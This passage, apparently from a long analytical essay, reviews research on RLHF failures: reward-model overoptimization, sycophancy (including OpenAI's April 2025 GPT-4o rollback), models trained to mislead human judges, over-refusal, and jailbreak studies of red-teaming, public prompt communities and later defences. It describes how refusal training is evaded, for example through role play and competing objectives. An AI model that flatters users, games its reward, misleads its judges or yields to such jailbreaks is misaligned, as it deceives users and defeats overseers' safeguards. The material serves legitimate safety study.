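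Gao and colleagues fitted the formulas to data rather than deriving them from a theory. However, they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for only up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to 60,000.

### Why the curve turns down

The study bears on the premise that reasoning alone couldn't settle how RLHF would fail. Goodhart's law, the old adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, had already led people to expect trouble of some kind. The simplest version of it doesn't predict a fall, though. Suppose a proxy score is true quality $X$ plus independent random noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Picking answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, and the share of the apparent gain that is real is

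$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

where Var is the variance. If quality and noise vary equally, half the gain is real. The result is disappointing, but true quality never goes down, however hard anyone optimizes.

Noise alone could not explain why the measured curves went down. Gao and colleagues think the decline came mostly from the reward model scoring answers unlike those in its training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when it no longer helps. On this reading, $\alpha$ reflects the noise and $\beta$ reflects the effect of unfamiliar answers.

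Two other results were unexpected. The larger language model didn't seem to exploit the reward model faster, since the true score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for a model of six billion parameters as for one of 1.2 billion. The KL penalty, which designers had added to the reward partly to prevent such exploitation, worked like stopping the training early and didn't improve the true score available at any given KL divergence. However, the researchers compared only two sizes of language model, and they warned that the result on the penalty could depend heavily on their settings.

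The gold model is itself a reward model, and it can misjudge answers. Asked "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the language model produced the right answer, a sponge, among its first ten tries, with a gold score of 0.48. After 30,000 tries, the answer the proxy scored highest was a definition of a pothole. The gold model gave it 0.55, though most people would disagree that it was the better answer. The study's curves therefore describe how a proxy diverges from the gold model. They don't cover failures like the robot hand's, in which the final judge is wrong. They also don't cover a model that deliberately manipulates its reward model, which Gao and colleagues thought their systems were too weak to do. They warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could.

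### Paid raters, programs and customers

Researchers made all the findings from 2017 to 2020 without a commercial product, so at least these lessons did not require one. Contractors, the researchers themselves or a program supplied the feedback, and the text came from public collections of books, Reddit posts and news articles.

The 2022 curves drew partly on a commercial service. They didn't require customers to judge anything, but their gold model came from InstructGPT, and some of the prompts used to develop InstructGPT came from people using OpenAI's API. The service probably wasn't essential, since Gao and colleagues saw similar-looking curves in WebGPT, a research project on answering questions with a web browser.

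Released assistants are better evidence for the value of products, because they showed reward hacking in forms that a summarizer couldn't. They padded their answers, hedged when a question had a clear answer, and refused harmless requests (*over-refusal*). But the padding doesn't support the case for a public chatbot, because it was already known. Summarizers had shown length bias, Gao and colleagues had seen overlong answers in other experiments with InstructGPT's setup, and OpenAI knew ChatGPT was wordy when it launched it. The InstructGPT paper had also reported hedging, and suggested that this might be partly because the instructions told labelers to reward humility about what the model knew.

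Over-refusal is a stronger example, because it could hardly arise until developers trained assistants to refuse. Even so, Anthropic encountered it before releasing Claude. Its paid raters had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and the assistant trained on their ratings also became evasive when requests were only controversial. OpenAI described the same fault in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 and attributed it partly to gaps in its instructions to labelers.

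Customers add a wider range of requests. A company that hires raters chooses most of what they see, and it won't think of every innocent question that sounds dangerous, such as a programmer asking how to kill a process. Real use shows which of these questions a model refuses and how often. This information is useful and hard to get any other way, but it concerns the extent of a failure that paid raters had already exposed. Developers also learned from users by turning their ratings directly into a reward, with worse results.

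### Changes in practice

OpenAI first changed how it managed the workers it hired to compare summaries. The 2019 team had collected judgements while the model trained, so the reward model had often learned from a careless worker's answers before anyone noticed the problem. When picking the best of four summaries, researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the workers less than half the time. For the 2020 project, OpenAI sent out comparisons in large batches, wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave workers regular feedback. When choosing between two summaries, workers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with one another.

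Copying also declined, though better raters may not be the only reason. The 2020 models started from a model trained on human-written summaries. When the 2019 team tried the same approach, whole-sentence copying fell to 6% for Reddit and 30% for news, but accuracy also fell considerably.

Batches also offered a compromise between the two versions of the Pong experiment. Engineers train against a fixed reward model for a while, collect comparisons on the new outputs, retrain the reward model and repeat. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that if training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, the final true score rises by $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. They did not measure this gain, and the calculation assumes that the coefficients stay the same from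 round to round.

OpenAI addressed over-refusal differently in GPT-4. It added automated graders that checked answers against a written rubric, and it rewarded the model for not refusing requests known to be safe. The score therefore no longer measured only the labelers' general preferences.

None of these changes removed the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in direct preference optimization and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge of true quality, the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods well, although a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and distance but didn't stop overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

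Reward models still can't be guaranteed to resist reward hacking, which has also appeared in reasoning models and agents since 2025. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats overoptimization as a long-standing concern and accurate scaling laws as a future goal. It notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons without finding an explicit law for its effect. A developer that collects twice as much human feedback therefore can't use their work to calculate how much further it can safely train a model. It has to pause training periodically and ask people whether the outputs have really improved, which works only for faults that people can see.

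## Sycophancy, from research finding to product failure

Human raters can miss sycophancy more easily than a garbled summary, because the person rating an answer may also be the person it pleases. The usual explanation for sycophancy is that raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns this preference, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to act on it. This leaves open how strong the preference has to be to have this effect, and whether more training always makes it worse. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, answered both questions for an idealised version of the training.

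### How a mild preference grows

Suppose a user says something false, and every possible answer either agrees or corrects it. Before reinforcement learning, the model agrees with probability $p$. As in the example about tides, training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. Let $m_1$ be the average multiplier for the agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average for the correcting ones, counting each answer by how often the untrained model gives it. The probability of agreement then changes by

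$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Only $m_1 - m_0$ can be negative, so agreement rises if $m_1$ is larger and falls if $m_0$ is. (Shapira and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse of the quantity here.)

The table below uses invented numbers for a model that starts out agreeing 20% of the time. In case 1, every agreeing answer scores half a point more than every correcting answer. In case 2, every correcting answer scores 1. Nine-tenths of the agreeing answers score 0, and the other tenth, which are unusually charming, score 3.

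| KL penalty $\beta$ | Agreement in case 1 | Agreement in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% |
| 2 (light training) | 24% | 17% |
| 1 | 29% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 58% |
| 0.1 (heavy training) | 97% | over 99.9% |

Raters need to choose the agreeing answer only 62% of the time to produce a half-point gap, yet the heavily trained model agrees 97% of the time. In case 2, the reward model scores correction higher than agreement on average, by 1 to 0.3, and light training makes the model less sycophantic. Heavier training then steers the model towards the minority of agreeing answers that are charming. A developer who checked only after light training would conclude that the reward model was discouraging sycophancy.

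Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, the effect is largest when the model is unsure. If the model agrees with a falsehood only once in a thousand answers, a half-point gap with $\beta = 1$ raises the rate to about 1.6 in a thousand.

The gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If raters' choices fit the reward model's formula, agreeing answers score higher on average exactly when the raters' average log-odds of choosing agreement are positive. Raters can therefore prefer agreement in most pairs and still train the reward model to favour correction. If they choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 2% of the time in the tenth, where the flattery is absurd, the average log-odds are about −0.21 and correcting answers score higher on average.

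Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour sycophancy. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common as the number of answers grew, so the mechanism is real. On the other prompts, which were the majority, it made sycophancy rarer.

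They also derived a remedy that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false claim. A penalty of $\beta \log(m_1/m_0)$, or half a point in case 1, is just enough to stop agreement from rising, and they proved that it disturbs the rest of the training as little as possible. They haven't trained a model with it. The penalty also requires a reliable detector of agreement, including agreement by tone or omission, and a model could learn to exploit the detector as it would any other reward.

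### The studies of 2022 to 2024

Ethan Perez and colleagues published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's launch and before Anthropic sold an assistant. In some tests, the user introduced themselves as holding a view on politics, philosophy or language research, then asked a multiple-choice question about it. The models, which Anthropic had trained on human feedback to be helpful, tended to choose the answer that matched the user's view. Shapira and colleagues cite the study as one of several showing that sycophancy tends to increase with model size.

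These tests were artificial, since few people state their politics before asking a question. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta more realistically. They posed as users asking for comments on an argument, poem or maths solution, sometimes adding that they had written it, liked it or disliked it. The assistants were more positive about work the user claimed to like and more critical of work the user claimed to dislike. When the researchers replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least. The assistants also went along with users who credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, though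 the test used only poems they could attribute correctly when asked.

To find out whether human feedback was responsible, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected from raters. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choice. Raters favoured truthful answers, but matching the user's beliefs was also consistently among the most predictive features. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

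Optimization also had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 answers, which reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 came to give more flattering feedback and repeat users' mistakes more often. The model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so pretraining or supervised training must have contributed.

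They then wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a common misconception. To get persuasive falsehoods, they had a model write 4,096 sycophantic answers to each prompt and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Claude 2's reward model scored these answers above a plain correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, even though they didn't hold the false beliefs themselves and so had no pride to protect. Hiring more raters of the same kind therefore wouldn't solve the problem.

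More recent work finds that raters' preference for agreement is weaker and less consistent than the simple explanation assumes. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. They also separated cases where agreement was appropriate from cases where the user needed correcting, and found that much of this preference was for agreeing with people who were right.

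For false moral or interpersonal claims, though, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against agreeing. Whether human feedback teaches sycophancy seems to depend a good deal on who gives it and what the developer asks them to judge.

A model can also win approval by defending its own wrong answers. This exploits the same weakness in raters as sycophancy does, but it isn't quite sycophancy, since the user may have no opinion to flatter. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. They paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the outputs, giving them three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Human approval rose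 by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while correctness barely improved.

The human judges also got worse at spotting mistakes. For the stories, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. After training, the question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers, while the programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests its judges had time to try.

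*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems in the code behind these results, which would be among the most worrying in the field if they held up. During reinforcement learning, the reward model wasn't given the story, so it could score arguments only on how good they sounded. The question-answering model was given too little of the story to work out the answer in about 86–88% of cases, so it could learn little except how to sound right.

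Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the version with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They switched to a newer model that could read the whole story, showed the story to the reward model too, and had the question-answerer reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, whereas Wen and colleagues had seen no improvement. Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the judge's information, because real judges also lack the time to read everything.

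That reply is somewhat persuasive for the reward model, but much less so for a question-answering model that couldn't see the evidence. But the critics reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study, so they weakened the programming result without overturning it. The fairest conclusion is that RLHF can teach a model to mislead its judges when it can't give the right answer or isn't rewarded for doing so. Nobody yet knows how often ordinary training creates those conditions.

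None of these studies depended on millions of people using a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues needed finished assistants to test, but developers already offered those through APIs or as downloads. By late 2023 researchers had named sycophancy, found evidence of it in the leading assistants, partly explained it and released a set of tests that anyone could download.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it had launched in ChatGPT in May 2024. This was one of several regular updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, and OpenAI expected it to be fairly subtle. It combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

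Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made the problem worse, since users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI had also seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

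Before launch, the updated model's results on OpenAI's standard test sets, including those for behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide, and none of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy.

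Experienced staff also tested the model by talking to it, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said it felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few people's impressions. It chose to launch, and later said this was the wrong call.

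OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. As well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which OpenAI acknowledged could be a safety concern for people's mental health. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million and blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback.

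The thumbs-up data usually came from the people who had asked the questions, so users with mistaken beliefs were judging answers about their own mistakes. Ratings from paid labelers have this weakness to a lesser degree. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on users' ratings of answers to their own questions produces more sycophancy than training on independent raters' judgements. The large margin for false moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where users also rate answers to their own questions, fits this idea. But the overall preference for agreement was slightly stronger among Anthropic's paid raters, so the conjecture remains unproven.

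OpenAI had added users' approval to the reward and then checked the result partly by measuring users' approval, so the A/B test had the same weakness as the training. If the model had learned to win thumbs-ups by flattery, it should have been expected to get good ratings in the test too. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues had a separate "gold" score that showed when the proxy stopped tracking quality. OpenAI's closest equivalent was its testers' unease, which it gave less weight than the ratings.

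### A known failure without a test

This episode can support the case for learning from products. OpenAI missed a serious fault despite a broad set of tests, expert reviewers and a trial on real users, then found it within three days of full release. The company drew roughly this lesson, saying that it can't predict every issue and that real-world use helps it notice subtle problems and understand what matters to people. It said one of the biggest lessons was how many people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. No experiment with hired raters would have revealed this, because it is a fact about the public.

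But sycophancy was already a known failure. Perez and colleagues had published their tests for it more than two years before the launch, and OpenAI's alignment researchers had warned of the problem even earlier. By OpenAI's account, staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the company had research projects on related problems, such as mirroring users and emotional reliance. None of that work was part of the process for deciding whether to launch. OpenAI had neither a sycophancy test in that process nor a rule that a bad result could stop a release, and it could have created both without releasing anything.

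It's less certain that the published tests would have caught the problem. Sharma and colleagues tested whether models praised users' writing, backed down when challenged and agreed with users on matters of fact. The April model also encouraged people's anger and impulsive plans, which is different behaviour and harder to score. The test of biased feedback might have detected a problem, but OpenAI hasn't reported running it on the withdrawn model. So public use may well have taught OpenAI something about the forms sycophancy takes, even though sycophancy itself was no surprise.

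Contact with real users also didn't reveal the fault by itself. The people in the A/B test were real users, and their ratings made the update look better. The testers who felt that something was off were OpenAI's own staff, who needed only access to the model. After launch, OpenAI was watching early usage, internal signals and user feedback, but it doesn't explain in its account which of these was decisive. The most likely advantage of full release is that many people described the behaviour in words, which they can't do with a thumbs-up. OpenAI might have learned the same thing from a smaller trial that asked people what they thought of the model.

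OpenAI could train on thumbs-ups only because it had a popular chatbot, and those ratings probably helped produce the sycophancy that the public then exposed. A defender of early deployment can count the warning about user ratings as a lesson, and a useful one for any company that sells a chatbot. But it shouldn't count at full value, because a laboratory without a chatbot would have needed it much less, and ChatGPT had helped create the problem.

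OpenAI changed its procedures afterwards. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch even when the evidence was only qualitative, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. This may be the best argument for the value of the episode, since OpenAI made these changes only after one embarrassing weekend, despite two years of published research. But it is an argument about what gets a company to act, and it gives weaker support to the claim that researchers needed public release to discover how RLHF fails.

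As one of its planned fixes, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead of their immediate reactions. That should help when people come to regret bad advice, but not when they never realize the advice was bad.

### Whether sycophancy has fallen

Sycophancy appears to have fallen a long way on the simplest tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran short probes on recent models, such as false premises and pushback against a correct answer, and nearly every result was 0%. The samples were small, and the researchers concluded that the tests had become too easy. A model can pass such tests and still side with whoever is telling the story. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models tested, accepted the poster's framing half the time on ten posts from another benchmark, in which people asked whether they had behaved badly.

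Longer conversations are harder still. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models on 390 scenarios designed to draw out sycophancy over several turns. Failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. Five of the eight models failed about half or more of the scenarios. Of all the failures, 94% came after the first reply, so a test of a single answer would have missed them.

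Telling the models to put accuracy first cut these failures sharply, to 3.1% for Astra and 7.4% for Gemini. But the same instruction made them worse at giving support in 110 scenarios where some validation was appropriate. Gemini's failure rate in these scenarios rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, and Astra's from 0.9% to 15.5%. Grok, the least sycophantic model under the ordinary prompt, failed 26.4% of them even without the instruction. A developer that measures only sycophancy could therefore reward-hack its own metric by making the model cold.

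Comparisons over time don't show steady progress either. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) plotted models by release date and found no significant trend since 2024, though a few earlier models were somewhat less sycophantic. Every model it tested gave users more considerations for their position than against it. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini and found that the average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 to 1.83, then fell to 1.48. The rise was statistically reliable but small, and the newest generation was no better than the oldest.

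These studies define sycophancy differently, so their numbers can't be compared directly. Still, the pattern is consistent with developers having fixed the failures that were easy to test for and made less progress on the rest. OpenAI's test results looked good in April 2025 while behaviour the tests didn't cover got worse, which fits this explanation.

New product features can also add sycophancy that the training didn't. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models. Commercial assistants increasingly store information about their users, so deployment makes this failure more common. But the study used invented users, with profiles and conversation histories from a public dataset, so a developer could run the same test before turning the feature on.

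## Jailbreaks and what public release added

Chatbot users usually don't ask for flattery, but a user attempting a jailbreak wants the model to fail, can keep trying until it does, and can tell others what worked. A developer therefore has to know how its model behaves with its most determined users, who are also the hardest to hire as testers.

### Why trained refusals fail

Developers use the same kind of human feedback to make a model helpful and to teach it to refuse harmful requests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why this training fails.

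They called the first *competing objectives*. A chat assistant has learned to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can phrase a harmful request so that refusing it would mean ignoring a harmless-looking instruction or writing something very unlike ordinary text. If the objectives that favour answering outweigh the one that favours refusing, the model answers.

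The KL penalty builds some of this conflict into RLHF. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward model scores refusing a harmful request 4 points above answering it, and that $\beta = 1$. Ideal training then multiplies the odds of a refusal by $e^4$, or about 55. If the supervised model refuses a plainly worded request half the time, the trained model refuses it 98% of the time. But if an attacker finds a wording that the supervised model would refuse once in a thousand times, the same reward raises the refusal rate to just 5%.

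The second reason is *mismatched generalization*. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in styles and formats that no safety example used. It may follow a harmful request in one of these forms instead of refusing. In the example, the reward model would give refusing and answering the same score, so training would have no effect on refusals.

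Wei and colleagues tested the first explanation by changing their attacks so that the instructions no longer conflicted with refusing, and GPT-4 stopped giving harmful answers. They then built new attacks based on both principles and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 1.3. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts, including all 32 from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own *red teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail. The developers had used such examples to improve their safety training. An attack counted as successful if the model gave any answer on the forbidden topic, even an inaccurate one, so the results measure failed refusals rather than harm.

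Wei and colleagues argued that bigger models wouldn't solve the problem of jailbreaks. Competing objectives come from what developers train the model to do, and mismatched generalization could get worse as models learn to understand more kinds of input. The researchers concluded that safeguards have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Researchers still use this explanation, but it isn't settled. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for particular failures are poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) offers further support for mismatched generalization by combining techniques that a model can resist one at a time.

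### What paid testers found

About three months before ChatGPT came out, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) described how Anthropic had paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to attack its models. The workers tried to get an assistant to say harmful things in open-ended conversations, without knowing which model they were talking to. They made 38,961 attacks on four types of model, each in three sizes from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters.

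| Type of model | Attacks | Harmlessness score as models got larger |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language model, shown one example conversation | 5,152 | No clear change |
| Language model shown 14 examples of good behaviour | 21,957 | No clear change |
| Model that writes 16 answers and offers the least harmful | 3,981 | No clear change |
| RLHF model | 7,871 | Improved |

The models that chose among 16 answers were the hardest to attack overall, though often because they were evasive. RLHF models caught up with them at the largest size. This looked like good news for RLHF, since it suggested that refusals would become more reliable as models grew.

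But the harmlessness score came from a reward model, and Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to score highly on that same kind of reward model. As with OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings, the developer was measuring success with something close to what it had optimized. The workers also rated how well each of their attacks had gone, and those ratings showed no clear trend with model size. The ratings weren't very reliable either, since agreement on which attacks had succeeded was poor to fair when Anthropic had other people review 1,000 of the conversations.

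The attacks had gaps. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of them, and because Anthropic paid by the task, some workers saved time by reusing a template. Nobody tried to get the models to write malicious code, although the models had been trained on plenty of code. A few Anthropic staff who knew the RLHF model well found in informal tests that they could get harmful answers from it by asking it to play a malevolent character. None of the crowdworkers' nearly 39,000 attacks were of this type.

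### What the public found

ChatGPT's users began sharing jailbreaks almost as soon as it launched. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, all posted between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, posted by 803 accounts.

Most of the accounts (632) shared a jailbreak only once, but 28 kept refining and sharing them for more than 100 days. The most active account posted 36 over 250 days, and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard when those came out.

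Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreaks by wording into 131 "communities". About nine in ten communities had fewer than nine members and lasted 42 days on average, with only two accounts sharing them. The larger ones lasted 208 days on average, with 24 accounts sharing them across seven sites or chat servers. People copied and varied the jailbreaks that worked and forgot the rest, which amounted to a crude but effective public search for better ones.

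To test the jailbreak prompts, the researchers combined 55 of them, drawn from the 11 largest families, with 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, 69% on average with one, and 99.8% with the most effective one. Five of the prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days.

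These figures are less alarming than they sound. The restricted subjects included legal opinions and political lobbying as well as malware and physical harm. The tests used versions of the OpenAI models from March 2023, so a prompt that stayed online for 240 days may not have kept working on ChatGPT for that long.

### What release added

The number of attacks by Anthropic's crowdworkers is far larger than the number of public jailbreaks, but the two counts measure different things. The crowdworker count includes every conversation, whether or not the attack succeeded, while the public count includes only reusable texts that somebody thought worth sharing and leaves out an unknown number of failed attempts.

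The number of attempts matters most for rare weaknesses. Suppose that one attempt in 100,000 would reveal a particular flaw and that attempts are independent. The chance of finding the flaw in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^n$$

The chance is about 32% with 38,961 attempts and over 99.99% with a million. Real attempts aren't independent, because people repeat themselves and copy each other, so it also helps to have many different people. Fifty workers with similar instructions will probably run out of ideas sooner than a large public.

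The public was also more persistent. Most of the crowdworkers' conversations lasted one to four turns, after which the workers usually moved on to a new topic. On Discord, people worked on the same idea for months and adjusted it when OpenAI changed ChatGPT. The average jailbreak prompt was longest in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updated models with stronger security. A one-off study with paid testers can find a weakness, but it can't show how long a fix will last against people who want to get round it.

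Jailbreaks are the best evidence that developers learned something from releasing a chatbot to the public. Before ChatGPT launched, the largest published study of attacks on RLHF models suggested that larger models were harder to attack. A year later, it was publicly known that a single prompt could get a model to discuss almost any restricted subject, and that the same prompt often worked on a competitor's model. The most effective prompts written for ChatGPT succeeded 91% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 and 97% of the time on ChatGLM, a Chinese model. This pointed to a weakness in how the whole industry trained its models, which a developer testing only its own model might have blamed on its own data. Public jailbreaks also gave outside researchers examples to study, and Wei and colleagues found that competing objectives explained several well-known ones.

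The evidence from jailbreaks is much harder to dismiss than the evidence on reward hacking and sycophancy. No developer had assembled anything like the crowd that attacked ChatGPT, or could have known in advance which of its members would be good at finding jailbreaks.

Even so, the public mostly revealed the extent of a known problem. Anthropic's staff already knew that role play could defeat an RLHF model's refusals. Wei and colleagues needed only to send text to finished models, which paid API access allows, and prize competitions might have attracted some of the same people. The public also didn't share everything with developers. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their jailbreaks on public sites, to avoid detection, and one family of jailbreaks took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit.

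### From known attacks to defences

Knowing about an attack improves safety only if developers can then stop it, and early attempts were discouraging. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, 71% of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded less than 10% of the time. But when they changed 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, the prompts' success rate rose from 48% to 86%. OpenAI seemed to have blocked particular prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. Shen and colleagues also tested three separate harmful-content filters, and the best lowered the success rate by only nine percentage points.

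The clearest sign of later progress comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. It looks for *universal jailbreaks*, which work across a range of malicious requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, the head of its red team, contrasted these with getting a model to make a single toxic remark, because a universal jailbreak can help someone through a harmful project that takes many exchanges.

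The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. Expert testers tried to get both to help with biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness to succeed with the first, but over seven hours and a new jailbreak to succeed with the second, roughly 40 times as much work. The institute expected a novice to need far longer.

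Developers had therefore learned to make some attacks much harder. But public knowledge of a weakness did not by itself protect systems from it. In the 10-minute result, AISI used a publicly known weakness to defeat a leading system released in 2024 or 2025, well over a year after ChatGPT's users had started publishing jailbreaks.

AISI credited the improvement to extra layers of defence, including new kinds of safety training, separate programs that monitor conversations as they happen, and faster work to find and fix universal jailbreaks. So developers learned, in part, not to rely on the refusals that a model picks up from human feedback. This is consistent with the argument that those refusals have weaknesses that more of the same training won't remove.

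The 40-fold increase came from only two tests, in one of the best-defended subjects. AISI usually found it much easier to get help with other kinds of misuse, and it found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Across the models in a public attack competition, general ability explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance to attack ($R^2 = 0.097$). Wei and colleagues had predicted that scale alone wouldn't help, and this result fits their prediction better than it fits the trend in Anthropic's harmlessness scores. According to AISI, the effort a developer put into its defences mattered most.

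### Safeguards in late 2026

By the middle of 2026, some developers could block most known attacks and others still couldn't. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and combined them into 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as biology or cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives these results:

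| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

This is good evidence that published jailbreaks can lead to protection. Two companies' models withstood every attack built from the public record. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard for safeguards as built entirely from defences that developers already use. Google and xAI had access to the same public record, so a lack of public jailbreaks to learn from doesn't explain their models' weaker safeguards. An attacker who fails with one model can try another, so the stronger safeguards protect the public less than they protect the companies that built them.

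Safeguards that resist known techniques can still fail against experts who look for new ones. The security vendor Penligent reported that, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it was told about, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Earlier in the year, AISI had needed six hours to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI provided. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder. These times can't be compared directly with the seven hours for biological misuse, but they aren't evidence that the effort needed to find a new attack keeps rising steadily.

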